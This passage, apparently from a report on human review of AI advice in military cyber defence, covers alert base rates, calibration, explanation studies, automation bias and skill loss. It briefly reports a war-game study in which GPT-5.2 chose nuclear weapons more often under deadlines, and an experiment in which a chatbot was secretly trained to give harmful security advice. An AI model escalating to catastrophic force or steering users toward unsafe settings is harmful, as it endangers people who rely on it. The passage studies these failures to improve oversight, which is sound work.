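| Evidence for | 40 computers contacted its address between 00:50 and 01:40. On both machines that staff have examined, an unknown program opened the connection. |
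| Evidence against | Six of the 40 also contacted the address last month, before any other sign of an intrusion. |
| Main assumption | No approved software uses this address. The list of approved software is four months old. If the assumption is wrong, the claim probably is too. |
| Other explanations | A supplier's update service: unlikely (20–45%). A security test that nobody announced: very unlikely (5–20%). |
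| Confidence in the basis | Low, because the connection records come from one sensor and staff have examined only two machines. |
| Provenance | Sensor 12, records from 00:30 to 01:50; model version 4.2; three searches that the reviewer can run again. |
| Options | Keep watching with extra sensors. Block the address at the network's own boundary. Ask intelligence staff who owns the server. Seek a mission order for a two-hour disruption. |
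| Likely side effects | Watching lets the intruder continue. Blocking may alert the intruder and stop genuine updates. Disruption stops everything else the server does, and nobody has checked what that is. |
| What would change this | The supplier confirms that the address is its own, or the ally's gateway has recorded the same unknown program. |

This version doesn't recommend disabling the server, which is right because the proposal should remain advice only until people know more. A commander reading it would probably block the address at home and have someone call the supplier. The strike looks premature here, although both versions use the same network records.

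The likelihood and the confidence are in separate rows because they measure different things. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a judgment that a claim is 70% likely if it rests on one doubtful sensor. ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also defines the likelihood terms on a scale from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%).

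The row for evidence against the claim probably needs a separate search. A language model that has just classified the server as hostile can easily generate three supporting sentences, which may be accurate but incomplete. Engineers can have the system run a second search for records that would be odd if the claim were true, such as the six older contacts. If that search finds nothing, the entry should list what it covered.

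Analysts also ask for provenance. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts who used an AI companion for routine triage in a working security operations centre. When the researchers asked what would make them trust the tool more, one analyst wanted to see "how the Companion got to the conclusion". The model's written account may not show this, since it can be plausible without matching what the model did. A list of the searches the model ran, with links to the records they returned, lets a reviewer repeat those searches.

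A network tool is least equipped to fill in the side effects. Maathuis, in *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, describes a proportionality assessment that uses data such as the target's location and the characteristics of the malware. Traffic records in the logistics-network case contain very little of this data. If the tool marks side effects as "unknown", the commander can see that they still need to be investigated, but may mistake a blank or a zero for an answer.

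A recommendation can also be too cautious to use. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It also wants them to put the main message at the top and explain how a judgement differs from the previous one. If the judgement falls from "likely" to "even chance" in the 02:10 briefing, the first lines should give the commander the change and the new fact that caused it.

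Ten rows are too many for a reviewer with a queue of alerts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reviews work by Rastogi and colleagues, who found that generic explanations often fail analysts under time pressure, who need something concise that they can act on. When the decision is whether to isolate one office computer, the first screen may need only the claim, the best evidence on each side and the way to undo the action. A strike abroad leaves time to read all ten rows, and a commander should not approve one without that time.

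### How many alarms are real

Even a careful briefing can mislead if it starts from an alarm that people take too seriously. In the earlier calculation, with 100 hostile connections in 100,000, about 8% of alerts were right, and the share falls further when attacks are rarer. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events in a day, 100 of them malicious, and a tool again finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts would be right.

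The tool raises 90 true alarms (0.90 × 100) and 9,999 false ones (0.01 × 999,900), so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are real. The share is this low, even though the tool detects 90% of attacks, because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one.

The general formula uses *b* for the share of all events that are malicious, known as the *base rate*, *d* for the share of malicious events the tool finds, and *f* for the share of harmless events it wrongly flags:

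share of alarms that are real = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The alarms are still useful. An event picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, while a flagged event has a chance of about 1 in 112. That justifies checking the flagged event but is a poor reason to disconnect anything. However, checking a day's 10,089 alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, so staff would have to ignore most of them or only glance at them.

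Buyers tend to ask how many attacks a tool finds, but improving that number would hardly help here.

| Tool | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Finds 99% of attacks instead of 90% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Wrongly flags 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

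For nine alarms in ten to be real, the tool can wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Few organisations could reach that rate with a single tool, but adding a second one helps. If another tool with the original error rates checks the 10,089 alarms, it confirms 81 of the true ones and about 100 of the false ones, so the share of confirmed alarms that are real rises to 45%. However, the second check misses nine more attacks, and the improvement is smaller if both tools read the same sensor.

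### What the Army's figure for Panoptic Junction means

According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, Panoptic Junction first combines the Pentagon's records of how a system is built with threat intelligence to work out which risks matter most for that system. A second set of AI functions then searches the event logs for malicious or unusual activity. One aim is to catch intruders who "live off the land" by using the network's own legitimate tools. Their activity looks much like ordinary administration, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

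*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an article by the command's head of public affairs, reported that the prototype had "an impressive 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity". Pugh's figure of roughly 90%, which The Vanguard USA reported, dates from October 2026. Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate, so a commander can't use them to work out how likely a given alarm is to be real.

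The phrase "success rate" could mean several things. It could be the share of attacks that the platform finds, which was 90% in the worked example even though only 0.9% of alarms were real. It could be the share of alarms that prove real, in which case a commander could rely on an alarm but would know nothing about the attacks the platform missed. It could also be the share of all events that the platform classifies correctly. The figure would then be very poor, because a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of events correctly in the worked example.

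The first reading seems the most likely. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who led the command during the prototype phase, told DefenseScoop that the missed detections were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could count as benign. This is only partly reassuring, because an unsuccessful attack may be the first sign of an intruder who succeeds the next day. It also shows how much the rate depends on what the testers count as malicious. Barrett also said that one aim of the 12-month pilot that followed was to reduce false positives, which suggests there were enough of them to matter.

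The actual share of alarms that are true could be far higher than 0.9%. The platform concentrates on the weak points of each system, so it may examine fewer harmless events for each attack. If it can discard 900,000 harmless events without losing any attacks, about 8% of alarms would be true at the same error rates. We can't tell from the figures whether it does this. The difference between 87% and roughly 90% doesn't prove an improvement either, because the two rates may come from different tests.

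A commander would learn more from four numbers: how many attacks were in the test, how many the platform found, how many alarms it raises on an ordinary day, and how many of those alarms analysts confirm. These numbers matter more now because the Army wants the platform to act on what it detects. AFCEA quoted Pugh in August 2026 as asking how the Army can let Panoptic Junction "take action and actually do something". A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check when the platform only raises alarms, but it may take a computer off the supply network once the platform can trigger a response.

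### Calibration

A confidence score has a similar weakness, because a number such as 94% has no clear meaning until someone has compared the system's earlier scores with what turned out to be true. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated system rates at 70% are correct.

To check it, a person needs only a record of past claims and their outcomes. The table illustrates this with ODNI's terms and results from an imaginary advisory AI.

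| Term the AI used | What the term means | Claims made | Proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | 100 | 66 (66%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 40 | 28 (70%) |

The AI's "unlikely" and "likely" are reliable. Its stronger terms add almost no information, since "almost certain" claims are right about as often as "likely" ones. The last row rests on only 40 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, but even the top of that range is far below 95%. Until engineers correct the fault, the display should show "likely" for both "likely" and the two stronger terms, so that reviewers don't have to remember that the AI exaggerates.

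To make advice useful, confidence scores have to be well calibrated and also separate the alarms that are probably real from those that are probably false. In the base-rate example, a tool that attached a confidence of 0.9% to every alarm would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer wouldn't know which alarm to open first.

Calibration also depends on finding out later who was right. For proposal (a) this is fairly easy, because technicians can examine an isolated computer the next morning. For proposal (c) it may take months to learn who controlled the server, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. A force may have hundreds of resolved cases about infected office computers but only a handful about foreign servers, and a good record on the first kind is not evidence of accuracy on the second. For attribution, it is more honest to give a range of likelihood, with reasons, than a precise score.

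### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Early experiments gave little support to designers' common assumption that a reviewer who sees the AI's reasons will notice when they are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier successes with explanations came from tasks in which the AI was much better than the people. In one of these tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together about 75%. Explanations had made people more accurate, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

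The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. In their studies, 1,626 users either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone. But teams did not do significantly better when the AI's explanations were added than when only its confidence was shown. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

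A pilot study hints at the reason. Three groups of 50 people each judged 50 beer reviews. The first group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, the second also saw highlighted words that supported the answer, and the third saw highlights for the opposite answer too. The third group was less inclined to follow wrong advice than the second, presumably because the added highlights drew attention to evidence people would otherwise have skipped. However, the third group was less accurate overall. In the main studies, Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

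*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, was more hopeful. It acknowledged that earlier experiments had not found that explanations reduce overreliance, but argued that people will use an explanation to check the AI if checking takes less mental work than doing the task alone. In the logistics-network case, a link to the five log entries behind the claim makes checking quick, while a page of fluent prose about the intruder's probable methods may take longer to verify than the logs themselves.

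Both studies are several years old, and neither involved security analysts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) used a task closer to a reviewer's work. Its 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students with security training, sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each handled 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation. One style, the counterfactual, stated what would have changed the advice, for example that the alert would rank lower if the address weren't on a list of known threats.

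| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

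The last two styles did significantly better than the first two but did not differ significantly from each other. The written reasoning was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. When given the confidence display alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at it and rarely looked at the details.

These results are encouraging but don't show that any style helps people catch the AI's mistakes. Rajhans did not include a group that saw no explanations, and did not report separately how people did when the AI was wrong. A style could raise the overall score by persuading people to follow good advice more often, while making them worse at rejecting bad advice, as in the earlier experiments. There were only 96 decisions for each style. Rajhans calls the recommendations preliminary. She works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

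*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 people who work in security operations centres, also identifies over-reliance as a central concern about language models. Interviews can show that people are worried, but not how often they accept wrong advice. A force that wants to know whether its own display works would have to compare versions of it on cases where the AI is wrong, and report the results for those cases separately.

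### One recommendation or several options

The system can also show people evidence for and against several possibilities and let them choose, rather than giving them an answer to accept or reject. This approach is called *evaluative AI*. *ContextBuddy* (2025) used it in a study of intrusion detection, showing analysts evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending an answer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar tool, GridOptions, in the control room of a power grid operator. They argue that it draws on the operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI, but they cite no measured effect.

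A single recommendation is quicker and leaves less to misunderstand. It suits the decision whether to isolate an office computer, where there are only two sensible choices and a mistake is easy to reverse. Presenting several options makes more sense for proposals (b) and (c), because the choices differ in whom they harm and people have to weigh that. The original list of three proposals left out two options, watching the intruder and blocking the foreign address at home. Blocking the address might achieve most of what disabling the server would, without touching anyone else's property.

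A longer list of options can still push people toward one answer. If the software places the option it recommends between a reckless one and a useless one, the commander has no real choice. Reviewers should therefore be able to add an option and have the system present the evidence for and against it in the same format. The list should also be short enough to compare, perhaps four options, since a tired commander given fifteen will probably take the first.

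Ranking steers the choice more openly, but the reasons for the order can be hard to see. A system might score each option from 0 to 10 on how well it stops the intrusion and how well it spares outsiders. Suppose blocking the address at home scores 7 and 9, and disabling the server scores 9 and 3. If stopping the intrusion counts for 80% of the total, disabling the server ranks first, by 7.8 to 7.4. If the two count equally, blocking the address ranks first, by 8 to 6. Only the weights differ between the two rankings. A better display shows the two scores side by side and lists the options in a fixed order, such as from least to most forceful. If the software must rank them, the commander should be able to see and change the weights.

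Wording can also influence the decision, though less visibly. Calling a machine "the attacker's server" assumes who owns it before anyone has investigated, which "the server that 40 computers contacted" avoids. "Do nothing" sounds like neglect, so the display should name what people would be doing, such as "watch for one hour with two extra sensors". If disabling the server has a 70% chance of ending the intrusion, commanders should also see the 30% chance that the intrusion continues after the force has attacked a server abroad.

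Rajhans warns that labels such as "high risk" and "low risk" led people to accept or reject advice too early. Her prototype used continuous scales instead, so the experiment didn't test this directly, but the advice is sensible because a label hides the difference between 81% and 99%, as does a red banner. She also suggests telling people about blind spots, such as a type of device missing from the training data.

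The screen should show a countdown only if something real happens at zero, and the text should state what that is. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear weapons far more often in the games with a deadline, and people may also settle for the first acceptable option when a clock is running. If the screen reads "The next fuel requests go out at 02:40", the officer could hold those requests for ten minutes and use the time to ring the supplier.

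## Why reviewers trust machine output too much

A briefing that sets out the evidence on both sides can still fail, because a tired reviewer may not read past the first line. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and to discount evidence against it, or never to look for any. It often causes *over-trust*, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Careful reviewers can over-trust a machine too, because much of the behaviour that leads to over-trust is sensible most of the time.

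### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

A person makes an *error of commission* by following wrong advice and an *error of omission* by overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alert. In the logistics-network case, isolating the 40 computers would be an error of commission if they were only fetching a supplier's updates. If the intruder is also on a forty-first computer that the AI never flagged, and nobody looks there, that is an error of omission. An approval step can stop only the wrong isolation, because the AI proposed no action on the forty-first computer for anyone to review.

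In the classic demonstration, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Half of the students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The students who had only the flight instruments outperformed them. Skitka and colleagues argued, in a passage that the medical article *Black Box Warning* quotes, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. This would explain why students followed false instructions and why they missed problems the computer didn't report, since a student who has stopped reading the gauges will notice neither.

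In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence from medicine. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they found that wrong advice from clinical software led to errors of commission, and that the results depended on how the software presented its advice and how much effort users put into checking it.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) point out that people miss unflagged problems for several reasons, and that describing this as "over-reliance" can lead managers to choose the wrong remedy. A reviewer may know that the AI misses intruders but have no time to search for them, and telling her to trust it less would not solve that.

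### How a careful reviewer stops checking

Suppose the AI has flagged 60 machines this month and technicians have confirmed every one. The reviewer has good evidence that the tool works, and her own checks have found no errors. Reading the logs starts to seem like a waste of time, so she reads fewer of them. Her opinion of the tool may be accurate, but she is no longer looking for a case where it is wrong.

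A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same problem for clinicians. Better software may reduce the total number of errors, but users become less able to detect the ones that remain. As an illustration, suppose wrong recommendations drop from 10 in 100 to 2, while the share that reviewers catch drops from 80% to 25%. The number that get through then falls only from 2 to 1.5.

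An adversary can also produce a run of correct outputs on purpose. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people set up the security of a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as turning off the screen lock or running several antivirus programs at once. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of the advice about encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they already believed.

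Everyone in that experiment received the good advice first, so it can't show how much the good start contributed. Participants could not check anything online and were instructed to base their settings on the chatbot's advice. An analyst on duty would have more freedom to disagree but might have less time.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) examined the order of events in a simulated security operations centre. Participants who saw correct recommendations early often came to accept them almost automatically and decided faster. Those who saw misleading ones early kept overriding the system, even after it improved. The pattern is believable, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and not all of them were analysts. It also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some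 could have seen the errors earlier than others.

Heavy workloads also encourage reviewers to trust machine output. According to Fuchs (2026) in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, large organisations face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. Under these conditions, accepting the AI's verdict takes the least effort. According to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, checking can also cause omissions, because analysts who spend their time verifying false alarms are more likely to overlook a real threat.

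A hurried check may also fail without the reviewer knowing it. In some of the experiments that *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* discusses, people opened information that was sufficient to show the advice was wrong, but they didn't take it in and followed the advice anyway. So even when a log shows that a reviewer opened the connection records, she may not have taken them in.

Reviewers can also miss mistakes on quiet shifts. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* argues that nobody can watch a machine for hours and then suddenly identify its mistake and take over. Reducing the number of alerts helps only if the reviewer still has something to do.

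Reviewers may also trust language models too much because a model can state a guess in the same even tone as a fact, whereas a junior analyst who is guessing usually sounds unsure. In a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by SANS, a training organisation, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Confident but wrong output was one of the main complaints, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026).

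It is less certain that fluency alone causes over-trust. Malamas and Koutras found that people accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the effect of fluent language as plausible but untested in the studies it covers. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or reoffending with an AI's help, and adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change how often they followed the AI's wrong predictions.

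*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports contrary evidence. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgement with evidence and reasoning had about half the odds of answering correctly compared with unaided raters. Raters who saw only the judgement did not do significantly worse than unaided raters. Supporting material can evidently persuade people of a false claim, but this may be because of its content rather than how well it reads.

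Rank probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect. A sergeant who rejects the output of a system that her general has praised in public is also disagreeing with the general. Adding a colleague doesn't reliably help. In a separate flight study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow directives that other information contradicted. Each member may assume that the other has looked. Using a second program instead of a colleague may not help either. *Trusting the Tool* examines the same weakness in language models that audit software and may rely too much on another program's assurances.

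Holding reviewers accountable for the result may not stop them from trusting machine output too much. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots flying simulated scenarios, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to say so. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A reviewer questioned after a wrong isolation might therefore honestly describe evidence that never appeared on her screen.

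Finally, agreeing is usually less work. Approving a proposal may take one click, while refusing it may take a written reason, a telephone call and an argument with someone senior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Fear of blame for a mistaken override, which Amoroso and colleagues describe, also discourages refusal.

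### The same night on the supply network

In a hypothetical version of the logistics-network case, the 40 computers are fetching updates from a supplier's new server. The real intruder is using a stolen password on another machine, which the AI has not flagged.

The reviewer started her shift at eight in the evening. She opened the logs for each of the first 14 alerts, and the AI was right about all of them. By midnight she was opening the logs for one alert in five. At 01:55 the alert about the 40 computers arrived, with 90 others waiting. Its first line read "Command server identified". A second screen showed the six computers that had contacted the same address the month before.

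She does check the record of one machine, and finds that an unknown program made the connection, as the AI reported. This fits an intrusion, but it fits a new update program equally well. The list of approved software might have made her think of the second explanation, but it is four months old. To refuse, she would have to wake a major and explain why she doubts a system that has been right all evening. She approves the isolation and adds the note "logs checked".

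The reviewer looked only where the AI had pointed, so the confirmation adds little independent evidence, but the commander reasonably counts the AI's finding and the confirmation as two pieces of evidence. The liaison officer who might have known about the supplier sees that two people have already accepted the finding and doesn't ask. The alert has drawn everyone's attention to the 40 computers, and nobody examines a random sample of the others. By 02:15 the staff have isolated the wrong computers and left the intruder alone, and nothing anyone did would look negligent in the log.

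### What soldiers, doctors and analysts do with wrong advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary from features such as the shape of its tail. They then received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so more often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested than when they had described it as still in testing. The relationship between over-trust and experience of AI resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

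In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
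| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% figure, the kind often quoted, understates the problem because it includes trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets' predicted rate was about one in twelve. This is still a good result, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

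The cadets followed human and AI advisers about equally often. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately from this description, so the advisers described as well tested deserved no extra trust in this experiment, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, a claim of extensive testing is useful only if the tests were sound and resembled the task at hand.

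The order of steps may matter more than any of this. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, but a reviewer in the logistics-network case sees the AI's conclusion first and then looks for reasons to doubt it, which is harder. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, since respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

Much larger effects appear among doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The researchers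 simulated the AI, so the results reflect how people respond to advice they think is automated, not how often a real product would mislead them.

Other work with experts is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing realistic work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence for it. Expertise and a real stake probably help, but expertise did not protect the radiologists, who had only the image and their own judgement to go on. A network reviewer is better placed if she can ring the supplier and does so.

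For language models, the closest evidence again comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. Security researchers have mostly studied other questions. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts mainly asked it to explain commands and improve their writing, and they kept the important decisions for themselves. That is encouraging, but the model was poorly placed to decide anything because it had no access to the firm's internal systems. The researchers also did not study whether the analysts accepted wrong answers.

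Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security exercises to two focus groups of master's students. The ten who could use a language model did better on routine tasks than the eleven who couldn't, and their answers were more alike. But on harder questions, several of the assisted students chose the wrong defence strategy, and they often recommended redundancy, meaning spare systems, against threats that it does little to stop. The groups are far too small to give a reliable error rate.

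Experiments with intelligence staff are rarer still. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether pictures were genuine. Spotting a fake picture is a different skill from rejecting a plausible recommendation.

None of these experiments took place in a military cyber unit. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and its subjects were students identifying aircraft. Any rate of over-trust quoted for military cyber reviewers comes from studies of another profession.

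*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was about a quarter of the typical spread in scores (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuing update in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data, puts the gap at −0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so it isn't clear that the gap has grown.

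These averages don't measure over-trust. A team can do worse than the AI alone because people reject its good advice, and worse than the person alone because they accept its bad advice. The averages also compare the team with whichever partner does better alone, so a team can fall short of that standard and still outperform the person. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams outperformed the better partner when that was the person, and did worse than the better partner when that was the AI. A force therefore needs to know which of the two is better at each decision before it can expect human review to improve accuracy.

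### Patriot and Aegis

The American armed forces have used automated advice in air defence for decades. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles and can engage them with a great deal of automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were in the loop. War on the Rocks cites this as an example of why a human presence is not enough.

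Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the two systems in a case study in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET's summary, services can use the same technology differently, and their choices about doctrine, training, certification and operating procedure can each introduce automation bias. Efforts to reduce this bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible.

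An Aegis crew has also made the opposite mistake of trusting the system too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

A few accidents in two services aren't enough to isolate a cause, because the Army and the Navy differ in much besides their procedures. Still, the comparison gives a commander reason to look beyond the individual reviewer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that standing procedures may tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who follows such a procedure is carrying out her superiors' error, not showing automation bias, and she would have to disobey orders to act on better judgement.

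### Losing the skill to disagree

A person can reject wrong advice only if they know enough to recognise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators in automated industrial plants lose that knowledge. Designers automate the routine work, so operators practise less. They are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which tends to happen in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. Takeovers are harder in a more reliable plant because its operators have had fewer chances to practise.

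Wanda Jones-Heath has warned that Air Force operators must be able to work without AI in cyber operations. If software does the first sorting of traffic for two years, an analyst who once did it by hand will be slower and less sure. A recruit who joins during that time never learns what ordinary traffic on the supply network looks like. If the AI then misreads a supplier's update, both may open the right log and see nothing odd.

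Measurements of this loss of skill among cyber analysts are hard to find, and the nearest figures come from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without the AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres, such as in workload or the mix of patients, may have contributed. But the drop appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

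*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a small security study, found the reverse. In it, 34 people sorted phishing emails and 24 looked for intrusions with a language model's help. With that help, participants flagged fewer legitimate emails and missed fewer intrusions, and some of the improvement lasted when they later worked alone. This is consistent with the Polish figures, because the model mainly helped non-experts, who had much to learn from it in a short session, while the doctors had skills that could fade with disuse. A cyber unit could see both effects, with recruits improving quickly in their first weeks and experienced analysts slowly getting worse.

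Loss of skill would also directly increase over-trust, because an analyst who is less able to interpret the data has less reason to doubt the machine's output. The participants in Lit and colleagues' experiment doubted the chatbot mainly on subjects they already knew something about, and experience gave the radiologists some protection.

### When people ignore good advice

Human-factors researchers use *misuse* to mean over-reliance on automation and *disuse* to mean failing to use it when it would help. False alarms often cause disuse. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 events, fewer than 1% of alarms were real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time. With each dismissal she would grow more confident that dismissing alarms is safe, but she would miss all 90 attacks the tool had found.

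This *alarm fatigue* is a reasonable response to a bad tool, but a reviewer who learned to dismiss alarms may keep doing so even after engineers cut the false ones so far that most alarms are real. She might also trust a confident, well-written briefing too much on the same night. She can make both mistakes because they concern different outputs.

Analysts have reason to be suspicious of AI advice. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports that 89% of respondents to a survey by ISC2, a professional association, said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. That figure counts anyone who has seen at least one bad outcome, so it does not measure how often the advice is wrong. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied what security practitioners write on Reddit and found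 that unreliable output and the burden of checking it limit how much autonomy practitioners give the models.

The cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and their training doesn't seem to have reduced this. Some may have rejected it because they felt sure of their first answer rather than because they distrusted the AI, but the effect on the decision is the same. In proposal (a), a reviewer who wrongly rejects a real alert leaves the intruder free to spread.

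Following the machine is sometimes correct. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the AI judges 95% of infected office computers correctly, an unaided reviewer judges 85% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 18.5% of the computers. The AI will be right about 14.25% and the reviewer about the other 4.25%. The AI is therefore right in 77% of disagreements, and a reviewer who always insists on her own view makes the results worse.

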